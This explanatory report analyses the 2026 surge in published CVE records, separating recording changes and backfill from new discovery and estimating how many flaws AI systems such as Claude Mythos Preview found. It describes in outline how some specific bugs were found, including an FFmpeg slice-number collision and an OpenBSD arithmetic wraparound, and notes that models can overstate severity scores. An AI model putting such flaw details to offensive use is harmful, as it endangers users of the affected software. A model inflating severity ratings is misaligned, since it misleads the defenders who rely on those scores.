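# Attributing the rise in discovered software vulnerabilities: old bugs, new bugs, AI tools and human effort

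## The rise in published vulnerabilities and its four possible sources

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for example by reading private data, taking over a machine or crashing it. When a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives an entry in a shared international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number of new entries each month roughly quadrupled during 2026. In the same months, AI models became good at finding such flaws with little human help, which surely explains part of the rise. But people may also have been looking harder, developers kept shipping more software that could contain flaws, and some of the organisations that add to the list were clearing backlogs. Telling these sources apart takes several measurements, all of which depend on what one entry in the list represents.

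### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Two flaws should get separate identifiers if a developer could fix each one independently. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same piece of code share one identifier. The rules assign one identifier when it is unclear whether two problems can be fixed independently, and two when it is unclear whether two products share the code. Each CVE record, the public entry that describes one vulnerability under a standard identifier, therefore depends on someone's judgment about what counts as a single flaw.

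Issuers, formally called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the usual route to publication. A person or team finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor directly, through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for valid reports) or through a coordinator that passes reports on. The finder commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. An issuer reserves an identifier after accepting the report or confirming the flaw, and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, usually with the fix and a security advisory.

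Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco issue identifiers for flaws in their own products. Independent issuers such as VulDB and MITRE, a US non-profit, handle flaws that outside researchers report to them. Under the CVE Program's rules, the issuer whose scope best fits the flaw, often the vendor, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, another issuer can assign one. Issuers can later merge records, or reject those that turn out to be duplicates or not vulnerabilities, so the count for a past month can change.

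MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) is an example of a finished record. It concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and links to the finder's write-up and the project's advisory. A US government coordinator later added an assessment that demonstration attack code exists and that a successful attack gives the attacker total control.

This process takes time, and many findings never complete it. Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security told a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) that AI may well increase discovery, but that people still have to review and coordinate findings before they become records. A jump in the October count may therefore reflect a search someone ran in July.

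Most records also carry a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. In the system's current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 and above is "critical". NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that the score does not measure risk. A severe flaw may pose little risk if hardly anyone runs the affected program. When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD's analysts assume the worst case and score it 10.0, so a few "critical" ratings reflect missing details rather than known severity.

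Automatic search for vulnerabilities is much older than language models. Its main technique is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing works very well on flaws that random input is likely to trigger, but badly on others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. In that table, the value 65,535 means "no slice here". Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536, one of them is numbered 65,535. The program mistakes that slice for the empty marker and writes outside its own memory. The vulnerability dates from 2010,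 and no fuzzer had found the input that triggers it. A language model found the collision, which a person can also see by reading the code.

Fuzzing and AI discovery are becoming harder to distinguish. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that agents built on language models can now write the fuzzing set-up for a library, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes and adjust the next round. This could count as either method, depending on how each is defined.

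### The rise in numbers

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The company instead gave selected organisations, at first mostly large US firms, access through Project Glasswing for defensive work on their own and open-source software.

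The research group Epoch AI keeps a monthly series of all CVE records by publication date. The figures below come from its *Cyber vulnerabilities*, and the last column combines the high and critical severity bands.

| Month | All records | High and critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
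| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The number of published vulnerabilities averaged about 2,050 a month in 2022 and took three years to double, then quadrupled in the next ten months. Issuers published 106,057 records from January to November 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025.

Monthly totals are noisy, which makes it hard to date the start of the rise. The total went from 3,009 in November 2025 to 5,432 in December. Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the March total of 5,923 looks like a first sign of its effect, but it is not far above the December total, and the April total was lower. The rise is much clearer from May onwards, since every month through November set a new high. The total grew only slightly from 17,001 in October to 17,223 in November, but one flat month is not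 enough to establish a plateau.

The total includes records from issuers with very uneven standards, so Epoch AI also separately counts high and critical records from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before the Mythos announcement, the most these organisations had published in a month was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, five times the earlier maximum. They are mostly vendors and projects describing flaws in their own products, so junk reports from outsiders are not a good explanation for the increase. Epoch AI cautions that part of the spike may come from more people taking an interest in finding bugs, rather than from bugs becoming easier to find.

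The published figures probably also understate how many bugs had been found by any given date. By 22 May, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had identified more than ten thousand high or critical bugs, not all of them public. In all of May, all issuers worldwide published 3,247 records at those severities.

### Crossing the age of the bug with its finder

The possible explanations can be grouped by when each vulnerability entered the code and who found it. An old bug is a flaw that was already in released code before a stated cut-off date, and a new bug is one that developers introduced after that date, regardless of when either was discovered. A bug is AI-found if a system built on a large language model did the search itself. These distinctions give four sources: old bugs found by AI, old bugs found by people, new bugs found by AI, and new bugs found by people.

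| | Found by AI | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Old bug** | A crash flaw in OpenBSD code from 1998, which Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 | Shellshock, a flaw in Bash code from 1989, which Stéphane Chazelas found in 2014 |
| **New bug** | A flaw in OpenClaw, launched in November 2025, which an AI system found within months | A second flaw in OpenClaw, which a human researcher found while checking the first |

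Writing N for the number of vulnerabilities found and published in some period,

N = N(old, AI) + N(old, people) + N(new, AI) + N(new, people).

Every flaw has a date on which it entered the code and a first finder, so the four counts add up to N by definition, and the sum alone can't establish causes. The change in N between two periods likewise equals the sum of the changes in the four cells, so one cell can shrink while the total rises. For example, if AI systems find old bugs before people do, N(old, people) could fall even if as many people are searching as before.

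The OpenBSD case is a very clear example of an old bug found by AI. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and the bug is in a feature its developers added in 1998 that lets a computer tell a sender which packets of data have arrived. Carlini and colleagues explain that crashing the machine requires a packet number that is both below one limit and above another, which is possible only because the 32-bit arithmetic wraps around. Mythos Preview found the flaw without human intervention after the opening prompt, in about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

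Shellshock was an old bug that people found without AI, since no language model in 2014 could have found it. People have kept finding such bugs since. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found severe flaws at least ten years old among the disclosures of 2025, although at a much lower rate than in 2026. Only 268 records from 2025 name an AI system as finder. The true number may be higher because most records name no tool, but it would have to be much higher for AI to have found most of that year's old bugs.

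OpenClaw provides examples of new bugs found by AI and by humans. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates its public launch to November 2025, so a flaw found in late January 2026 had been in the released software for three months at most. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the security company's AI system audited the code and flagged a critical vulnerability. The researcher who investigated it chained it with a second vulnerability, found by a human, into an attack that needs one click from the victim. The post's title has only one CVE identifier, so the second vulnerability may not have added to the count. The University of Toronto attributes the discovery to "security researchers at DepthFirst", so anyone relying on its notice would count the AI's find as a human one.

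Some cases do not fit either column well. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, describes how Naveen Sunkavally used Anthropic's Claude to help find a flaw in ActiveMQ, a widely used message-passing program. Sunkavally has the model make a first pass through the source code, sets up a test target for it, and then decides which results are worth reporting. Under the strict definition, this AI-assisted find belongs with the finds by people because a person led the search. A looser definition would move it, and many cases like it, to the AI column without changing N.

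The rows have a similar problem, because a bug is old only relative to a cut-off date. The OpenClaw flaws are new bugs if the cut-off is 1 January 2025, but any that were already in versions released before 2026 become old if it is 1 January 2026. The sensible date depends on the question. The cut-off should fall just before capable models arrived if the question is how fast AI is finding the flaws that had built up before it could search for them. It should fall earlier, when developers adopted AI coding assistants, if the question is whether code written since then has more flaws. With any fixed date, the new-bug row also tends to grow over time, because each month adds code written after the cut-off.

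The identity doesn't apply to raw record counts, because it describes flaws found, and the number of records can rise with no change in discovery. Linux became an issuer of vulnerability identifiers in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, went on to assign them to thousands of bug fixes. An analysis has to remove the effect of such recording changes before dividing the rise among its sources.

*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists several causes of the rise besides AI discovery. One is that issuers are clearing their backlogs, which is a change in recording. Another is the continued growth of the world's software, which adds to the new-bug row. A third is that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. That scrutiny would mostly turn up old bugs, and it could add to either column, depending on whether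 AI tools or people do it. "AI" and "more scrutiny" are therefore not really rival explanations.

### Accounting share and causal effect

Suppose the four cells were known exactly. It would still be unclear how much of the rise is "due to AI", because the phrase covers two different quantities. The accounting share is the fraction of discoveries in which AI did the finding:

accounting share = [N(old, AI) + N(new, AI)] / N.

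The causal effect of the AI tool is the number of vulnerabilities discovered minus the number people would have discovered without it. No record contains the second number, because the tool was in use that year.

AI's accounting share and its causal effect can differ widely. Suppose that in one year AI finds 80 bugs and people find 20 others, so AI's accounting share is 80%. If people would have found 50 of those 80 that year without AI, as well as their own 20, the total would have been 70 instead of 100. The causal effect of AI is then 30 extra discoveries, or 30% of the year's total, and a headline could correctly use either percentage.

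The gap also depends on the period measured. People might have found another 20 of the remaining 30 over the following five years. Over that longer period, AI would have added only ten discoveries and made the other 70 sooner. Finding a bug sooner can matter a great deal to anyone who would have been attacked in the meantime, but it is different from finding a bug that nobody would ever have found.

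AI assistance, by contrast, increases the causal effect. If 15 of the 20 bugs in the people column were AI-assisted, and the researchers would have missed them working alone, the year's total without AI falls to 55 and the causal effect rises to 45. The accounting share stays at 80%.

The effect attributed to AI also depends on what it is compared with. Mosk estimates a causal effect by comparing firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not. The firms without it still had other, weaker models, so the result is the effect of access to Mythos Preview over the next best tools. The effect of AI compared with no AI at all could be quite different.

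## Removing changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded

The split into four sources applies to flaws found, whereas the CVE list counts records published. A simple sum relates the two. Let D(t) be the number of real flaws that people and AI systems find in month t, and let p_k be the fraction of them for which an issuer publishes a record k months later. The number of records published in month t is then

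R(t) = p_0 D(t) + p_1 D(t−1) + p_2 D(t−2) + … + B(t),

where B(t) counts records that correspond to no recent find, such as new identifiers for flaws that have been public for years. A rise in D is a rise in discovery. A change in B or in the fractions p is a recording change.

The fractions add up to less than one because many finds never receive a record. R can therefore grow if issuers start publishing a larger share of the flaws they know about. R also rises temporarily if they publish sooner. If the usual delay falls from three months to one, the list gets a one-time addition of two months of finds, and the count then returns to its old level.

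### From a find to a record

Someone first has to check that a suspected flaw is real and matters for security. The share of reports that pass this check varies enormously. According to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, but the project's security team accepted only one. Lbath and colleagues found that the confirmed share ranged from about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The number of raw reports is therefore a poor substitute for the number of recorded vulnerabilities.

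Vulnerability counts miss some real flaws because developers catch them before release. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes AI tools that scan each proposed change to the Chrome browser, and credits them with blocking more than 20 vulnerabilities in May. Google publishes security bugs that reach Chrome's stable version, so flaws blocked earlier are not counted.

Duplicates appear at the next step, when finders report flaws to the vendor or project. At the CVE Program's July forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom described organisations that find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from outside months later. Duplicates help show what others would have found, but they mainly delay the count, because someone has to read and match them. If the issuer misses one, the flaw is counted twice until someone spots the second record and rejects it.

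The issuer then reserves an identifier, but the reservation date is a bad guide to when the flaw was discovered. In UpGuard's *Oracle Just Shipped 1,449 Security Patches in One Quarter* (2026), an analysis of the software company Oracle's July release, the median identifier was reserved 13 days before the fix. UpGuard points out that a flaw found internally gets its identifier around the time of the patch, whether the vendor found it last month or five years ago.

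Waiting for the fix is often the longest delay. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors, gives them 120 days to fix each one. In a sample of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found yearly medians of 96 to 119 days from report to release between 2016 and 2026. Chrome is much faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026. A jump in discovery in April could therefore appear in Chrome's records in May or June, but not until August in records of vulnerabilities reported through the Zero Day Initiative.

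Those stable medians are also evidence against faster publication as the cause of the rise. There are exceptions. For example, the Linux kernel's maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, which removes the waiting period. But a shorter delay adds only a one-off batch of records, and the monthly total kept growing from May to November.

Many reports never lead to a fix. According to Lbath and colleagues, by early November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165. It had sent another 1,871 after review by an outside firm, and maintainers had fixed 464 of those. About 4,450 reports remained without a fix. Some may be wrong or trivial, but vulnerabilities are usually recorded when they are fixed, so most of the real flaws among these reports were probably still missing from the count.

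The publication process delays vulnerability records and bunches them together. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that the company has missed its publication targets since mid-April, with processing times growing to a week and then, for many advisories, to several weeks. Oracle, which used to release security fixes quarterly, added monthly releases in May. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the count often dips because staff are on holiday or ill.

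The total can depend on the unit counted and on which parts of an advisory are included. Oracle's July release contained 1,449 patches, which its *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026) matches to 1,434 distinct CVE identifiers. UpGuard counted 1,461 identifiers by including those in footnotes, while the security firm Tenable counted 1,235 from the main tables.

### Backfilled records and new issuers

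The term B(t) was clearly not zero in early 2026. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared the records that individual issuers published from January to April with the same months of 2025:

| Issuer | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
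| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub issues CVE identifiers for open-source projects that it hosts. Gamblin attributes GitHub's growth to a larger curation team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that previously had only GitHub's own. VulnCheck also records old flaws. Garrity explains in *Helping Improve and Scale the CVE Ecosystem* that the company assigned hundreds of identifiers to flaws that already had working exploits in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. In October 2025, VulnCheck published a record for a flaw whose exploit had been public since January 2017.

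That record is CVE-2018-25120, and the year in its name helps to identify backfill. Since late June 2025, VulnCheck has used the year a flaw became public in its identifiers, so an analyst can exclude its records with old years. Before then, VulnCheck gave many old flaws a 2025 identifier, so this test would miss them.

But backfill does not seem to explain all of GitHub's growth. GitHub's figures show that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, and old advisories waiting for an identifier don't generate new private reports. Projects asked GitHub for almost 4,000 CVE identifiers in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier, and GitHub granted 91–94% of requests throughout the surge. A GitHub manager whom Garrity quotes said that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than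 about 7%, so the volume did not come from one bulk submitter.

Part of the increase in private reports may still come from people changing how they report vulnerabilities. More than 1.7 million repositories have GitHub's private reporting turned on, and some people who use it might once have sent an email or posted in public. But the number of vulnerability records GitHub publishes was already growing before this. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* gives 2,903 records for 2025, up 35% on 2024, and a forecast of over 50% more in 2026 if the trend continued. A 50% increase would mean about 4,350 records for the year, and GitHub had published almost that many by the end of April.

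New issuers can raise the total number of records or only change who issues them. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported in May that more than 500 organisations could issue identifiers, including 23 recent additions. When a vendor takes over identifiers that MITRE used to assign, the records change issuer but the total stays the same, which is how Gamblin explains MITRE's 29% fall. But a new issuer may also record flaws that nobody previously sent to MITRE, which raises the total.

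Linux had that effect when it became an issuer in February 2024, so any comparison that starts earlier has to allow for the change. The change can't explain why the count is higher for 2026 than for 2025, because Linux was an issuer throughout both years.

### Severity scores

Counting only high and critical records removes many trivial ones, but the result then depends on scores that may change, and a revised score can move a record into or out of the count. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) reports 81.6% agreement between VulnCheck's scoring and that of NVD's analysts. In one example, NVD's analysts considered an attack easier than VulnCheck had, which raises the score, but saw no evidence that it affected anything beyond the vulnerable component, which lowers it.

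AI may also inflate severity scores. Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that models can overstate severity, particularly when asked for a score without being made to work through the criteria. NIST, the US agency that runs NVD, will also check fewer scores, because it announced in April that it would no longer add its own analysis to every record.

Lbath and colleagues tested whether a changing mix of issuers could explain the higher share of severe records. They held the mix at its 2025 level, and the share rated high or critical still rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. The changing mix therefore does not explain the rise, although issuers may have begun to give high scores more readily. Most of the added records are also unlikely to be trivial old advisories, because those would have lowered the share.

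### A forecast as the baseline

Counting the "extra" records requires an estimate of how many there would have been if earlier patterns had continued. An obvious candidate is a forecast made before the rise, such as the one that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, published on 11 February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the forecast's median was 59,427 records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

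In June, FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported that publications through April were 46.3% above the projected level. Gamblin, whose data lie behind the revision, calculated that percentage from monthly projections that add up to only 43,757 for the year. Those projections gave 13,873 records for January to April, and issuers published 20,293. But the excess was only about 2% against an even monthly share of the headline median of 59,427, which comes to 19,809 for the four months.

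Gamblin produced the revised figure, 65,632 before rounding, with exponential smoothing, which extends the level and trend of a series and gives recent observations more weight than old ones. The method was applied to daily counts up to 30 April, on the assumption that issuers would carry on as they had. Gamblin warned that the total could be much lower if GitHub finished its backfill.

The forecasts were too low. The year's total passed 66,000 during September. Issuers published 16,949 records in October, compared with a revised forecast of 5,784, and 17,223 in November. If they publish more than about 11,600 in December, the year's total will exceed even the upper limit of FIRST's very wide February forecast interval.

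By October, the excess was about 13,200 records over the February monthly projection and 11,200 over the revised one, so the choice of forecast made little difference. Neither figure measures AI discovery. The February projection left out GitHub's and VulnCheck's expansion, so its excess includes their backfill. The revised projection was based on data that already contained some backfill and some early AI finds, so subtracting it removes part of both from the excess.

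### Change points as the baseline

Instead of predicting 2026 from earlier years, an analyst can look for the dates on which growth sped up. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* did this with a segmented Poisson model of monthly records since 2017. The Poisson distribution is a standard description of how counts vary around an average. "Segmented" means that the average may follow one growth rate up to some date and another after it. With a single break at month τ, the expected count μ(t) follows

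log μ(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

The logarithm of the count grows by b per month before the break and by b + c per month after it, so a positive c means acceleration.

Adding breaks always improves the fit, even if they only follow noise. Empirical Security therefore chose among models with the Bayesian Information Criterion,

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of months and L the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under the model. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With nine and a half years of monthly data, a break that adds two parameters (its date and the change in slope) has to raise ln(L) by about 4.7 to be worth including.

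The chosen model has a break in October 2022, when growth sped up. Empirical Security calls this "certainly before the AI era", so some of the growth in 2026 would have happened anyway. Monthly records grew by about 25% a year between 2022 and 2025, and another year at that rate would have brought them to roughly 5,000 in 2026. The actual average from January to October was nearly 9,000, so the older trend accounts for only about a fifth of the increase over 2025.

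Empirical Security then examined the 100 most prolific issuers individually and found a recent acceleration at only 24. This analysis dates from July 2026, too early to include most of the rise. Even in July, the monthly total was only a little over 40% of the way from its January level to its November level, and vulnerabilities found that spring were still waiting for fixes. The analysis would therefore miss an issuer whose output jumped in August.

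The figure of 24 also counts organisations, so it gives little indication of their share of the records. VulnCheck and VulDB both added many records but are not among the 24, because both have been accelerating ever since they began publishing.

Empirical Security acknowledges limits to the method. The model predicts badly because it assumes exponential growth within each segment, which can't last. A monthly model also doesn't suit issuers with quarterly releases, such as Oracle. A plain Poisson model allows for very little random variation, about 63 records either way when the monthly average is 4,000, but the actual total rose by more than 2,400 between November and December 2025. With data this uneven, a batch of publications can look like a change in trend, so a break in one issuer's series is weak evidence unless we also check what the issuer was doing.

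### Growth by issuer and type of issuer

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, an increase of about 50,100. The number of records rose in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

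Growth also differed by type of issuer. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, whereas their output had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Third-party issuers, such as research firms and bug bounty programmes, published 1.6 times as many, although their output had been growing faster than that of vendors since 2022. Together with the totals, these ratios imply that vendors and projects supplied roughly four fifths of the increase.

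Lbath and colleagues take this to mean that the owners of code have gained most from AI discovery so far. This is plausible because an owner can scan its whole codebase and fix what it finds without waiting for anyone. But part of the gap between 2.8 and 1.6 may come from how vulnerabilities are recorded. Those found by outsiders often take months to publish, so the third-party total for October still reflects searches made in the summer or earlier. The classification is also rough, because it follows the CVE Program's labels and groups issuers listed as a "hosted service" with vendors. If GitHub is in that group, its backfill raises the 2.8 figure.

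### How much recording changes could explain

Oracle is a useful test, because a sudden jump at one vendor is just what a change in bookkeeping might produce. Its July release contained 1,110 vulnerabilities with identifiers that Oracle itself had assigned, compared with an average of 102 in its quarterly releases from 2021 to 2025. UpGuard checked four explanations that involve no new discovery:

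- Oracle might have repeated fixes from its new monthly releases. Only 27 of the 1,461 identifiers had appeared in them.
- It might have swept up flaws in open-source components, which normally make up two thirds of a release. This time 77% of the identifiers were Oracle's own.
- It might have listed old flaws again. About 92% were appearing in an Oracle advisory for the first time, compared with 63% historically.
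- It might have begun assigning identifiers to flaws that it used to fix silently. UpGuard could not exclude this.

In its announcement, Oracle attributes the size of the release to factors including AI-powered identification and "expanded product coverage", so some of the jump may come from including more products. UpGuard found no announced change in disclosure policy, but only Oracle knows how many of the 1,110 it would have published under its 2025 practice.

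This uncertainty has little effect on the total. If the whole excess in Oracle's July release came from a change in disclosure, it would account for about 1,000 records, or 2% of the increase that Lbath and colleagues measured. Backfill could account for more. GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more records in January to April 2026 than a year earlier. If all of these were backfill, which GitHub's figures contradict, and backfill continued at the same pace through October, it would explain about 10,900 records, or 22% of the increase. Faster backfill later in the year would raise that figure.

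A much harsher assumption is that recording changes produced all the growth at the six issuers responsible for two thirds of the increase. The other issuers would still have added about 16,700 records, which is 42% of what all issuers published in January to October 2025 and an even larger percentage of what those others published. Recording changes may have inflated their totals too, but such changes would have had to occur at many organisations within the same few months. UpGuard's comparison shows that the rise was widespread but not universal by the second quarter. Microsoft and Red Hat each published 2.3 times their average for 2021 to 2024, VMware published 5.6 times its average, and SAP and Cisco showed no increase.

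Counts of bugs made before an issuer decides whether to publish a record are better evidence of discovery. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. A vendor can increase its record count by disclosing fixes it used to leave unpublished, but that does not increase the number of fixes. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* shows the same jump in the advisories. Flaws marked as "reported by Google" went from a handful in early April to 100 in a single release on 5 May. For Chrome, at least, a change in disclosure can't be the main explanation for the rise.

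Few other vendors publish the fix counts needed for this check, so silent fixes remain the hardest recording change to rule out. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of AI. Participants in the CVE Program's forum said that AI speeds up the drafting of records, and Google is automating its CVE descriptions. If a vendor discloses more flaws because AI has made records faster to write, AI caused the extra records even though it found none of the flaws.

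## Identifying which discoveries were made by AI

After accounting for changes in how flaws are recorded, an analyst still has to work out who or what found each one. A CVE record has a credits field where the issuer can list people, organisations and tools and give each a role, such as finder, reporter or coordinator. Issuers often leave it empty, and they have no standard wording for a flaw that someone found with the help of AI. The records that name an AI system therefore cover only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the flaws AI has helped find.

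### Where AI labels come from

In April 2026, VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or people working with it, but in several different ways:

- 28 Firefox records and one FreeBSD record credit named people "using Claude".
- Nine records credit the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".
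- Two records name only people, who work at Anthropic or at the AI security company Aisle.

The number of AI finds among these 40 depends on the labelling rule. Lbath and colleagues count a record as AI-named if its credit, or a list from a laboratory or vendor, names a system built on a language model or the organisation that runs it. All 40 qualify under that rule. If the credit has to name the AI itself, 38 qualify. Mosk treats "using Claude" as describing a tool used by the person named, which leaves at most nine.

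Vendors' advisories are another source, but vendors that scan their own code often describe their use of AI only in general terms. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, and according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), Microsoft credited AI discovery for the surge, but that statement doesn't identify which flaws AI found. Garrity quotes similar statements from Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google discloses less. Many of Chrome's release notes list only "reported by Google", and the company did not answer when SecurityWeek asked how many Chrome flaws AI had found and with which tool.

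AI laboratories also publish lists of their own finds. Google's public tracker for Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, listed 87 reports by October 2026, and Anthropic has a dashboard for flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software. Such lists can identify an AI find even if the CVE record credits nobody, but they have gaps. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* examined the dashboard's early entries in June. Only 14 of them showed a CVE identifier, although all the flaws had one. Several fixes also appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, so the maintainers may have found those flaws themselves. Aisle had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

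Trackers combine these sources. VulnCheck, for example, merges its own list of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The merged list covers more discoveries than either list alone, but its entries are labelled under two sets of rules. It also can't include a flaw found by a vendor's AI if the vendor never said that AI found it.

### Linking credits across sources

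Mosk made the most thorough attempt to identify finders missing from vulnerability records. The official CVE List names a finder for 43.4% of the 176,384 records published from January 2024 to October 2026. Mosk added acknowledgments from the advisories of 17 vendors, two disclosure programmes and three databases of open-source advisories. Mosk also used the "Reported-by" tags that developers attach to code changes, and links from CVE records to researchers' own write-ups. With these additions, 73.0% of the records have a named finder.

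The credits then needed a lot of cleaning, because one credit may contain two people, their employer and the bounty platform that passed on their report. Mosk split each credit into its parts, dropped coordinators and people who only wrote the fix, and classified each remaining part as a person, a team, an AI system, an automated tool or an anonymous finder. Mosk also merged names that shared an online handle or a GitHub account into one person. The resulting database has 41,299 finders, of which only 14 are AI systems and 10 are older automated tools such as fuzzers.

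The remaining gaps are far from random. These are some of the sources Mosk used:

| Source | Records covered | Share with a named finder |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome release notes | 3,324 | 100% |
| GitHub repository advisories | 10,900 | 70.5% |
| Microsoft's update guide | 21,615 | 30.3% |
| Linux kernel fixes | 18,157 | 25.3% |
| Oracle's patch releases | 6,387 | 9.3% |
| Red Hat's security data | 620 | 1.3% |

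Microsoft, Linux and Oracle are among the six issuers that produced two thirds of the rise in 2026, and all three leave most flaws uncredited. Mosk explains that vendors usually credit few flaws because they found most of them themselves, or because they thank researchers for a whole release instead of for each flaw. When a Linux fix has no "Reported-by" tag, the developer who wrote the fix, or a reviewer, normally found the flaw.

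If these cases count as internal finds, the share of flaws found by vendors' own teams rises from 4.0% to 14.7%, and the share with an unknown finder falls from 27.0% to 16.3%. Vendors' own teams are also best placed to scan code with AI on a large scale, so AI probably found a larger share of the flaws in records without credits than in records with them.

Naming the finder also doesn't show how they found the flaw. By Mosk's standard, "Reported by Google" is a complete credit, and so is the name of a researcher who ran an AI agent overnight. Linking sources is very useful for studying who finds flaws, but much less useful for studying how they find them.

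### How many records carry an AI label

Lbath and colleagues found 268 AI-named records for 2025 and 2,290 for January to October 2026. AI-named records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. All issuers together published about 50,100 more records in January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and AI-named records account for between 4.0% and 4.6% of that increase. The exact share depends on how many of the 268 records from 2025 fell in the first ten months of that year.

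*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities "attributed to AI-assisted discovery" in VulnCheck's merged tracker, or about 177 a month. Lbath and colleagues counted 229 a month, but issuers published far fewer records a month in the first half of 2026. Issuers published 34,000 to 37,000 records from January to June, and 2.4% to 2.8% of that is roughly 800 to 1,050, so the two counts nearly agree. The small excess over that range could come from the looser term "AI-assisted" or from flaws published before 2026, since Garrity doesn't say that all 1,061 date from that half-year.

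Anthropic's figures vary much more, because they refer to different stages of the same process. Garrity reported in July that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, of which only 126 had led to published CVE records. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its dashboard on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
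| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| CVE identifiers assigned | 230 |

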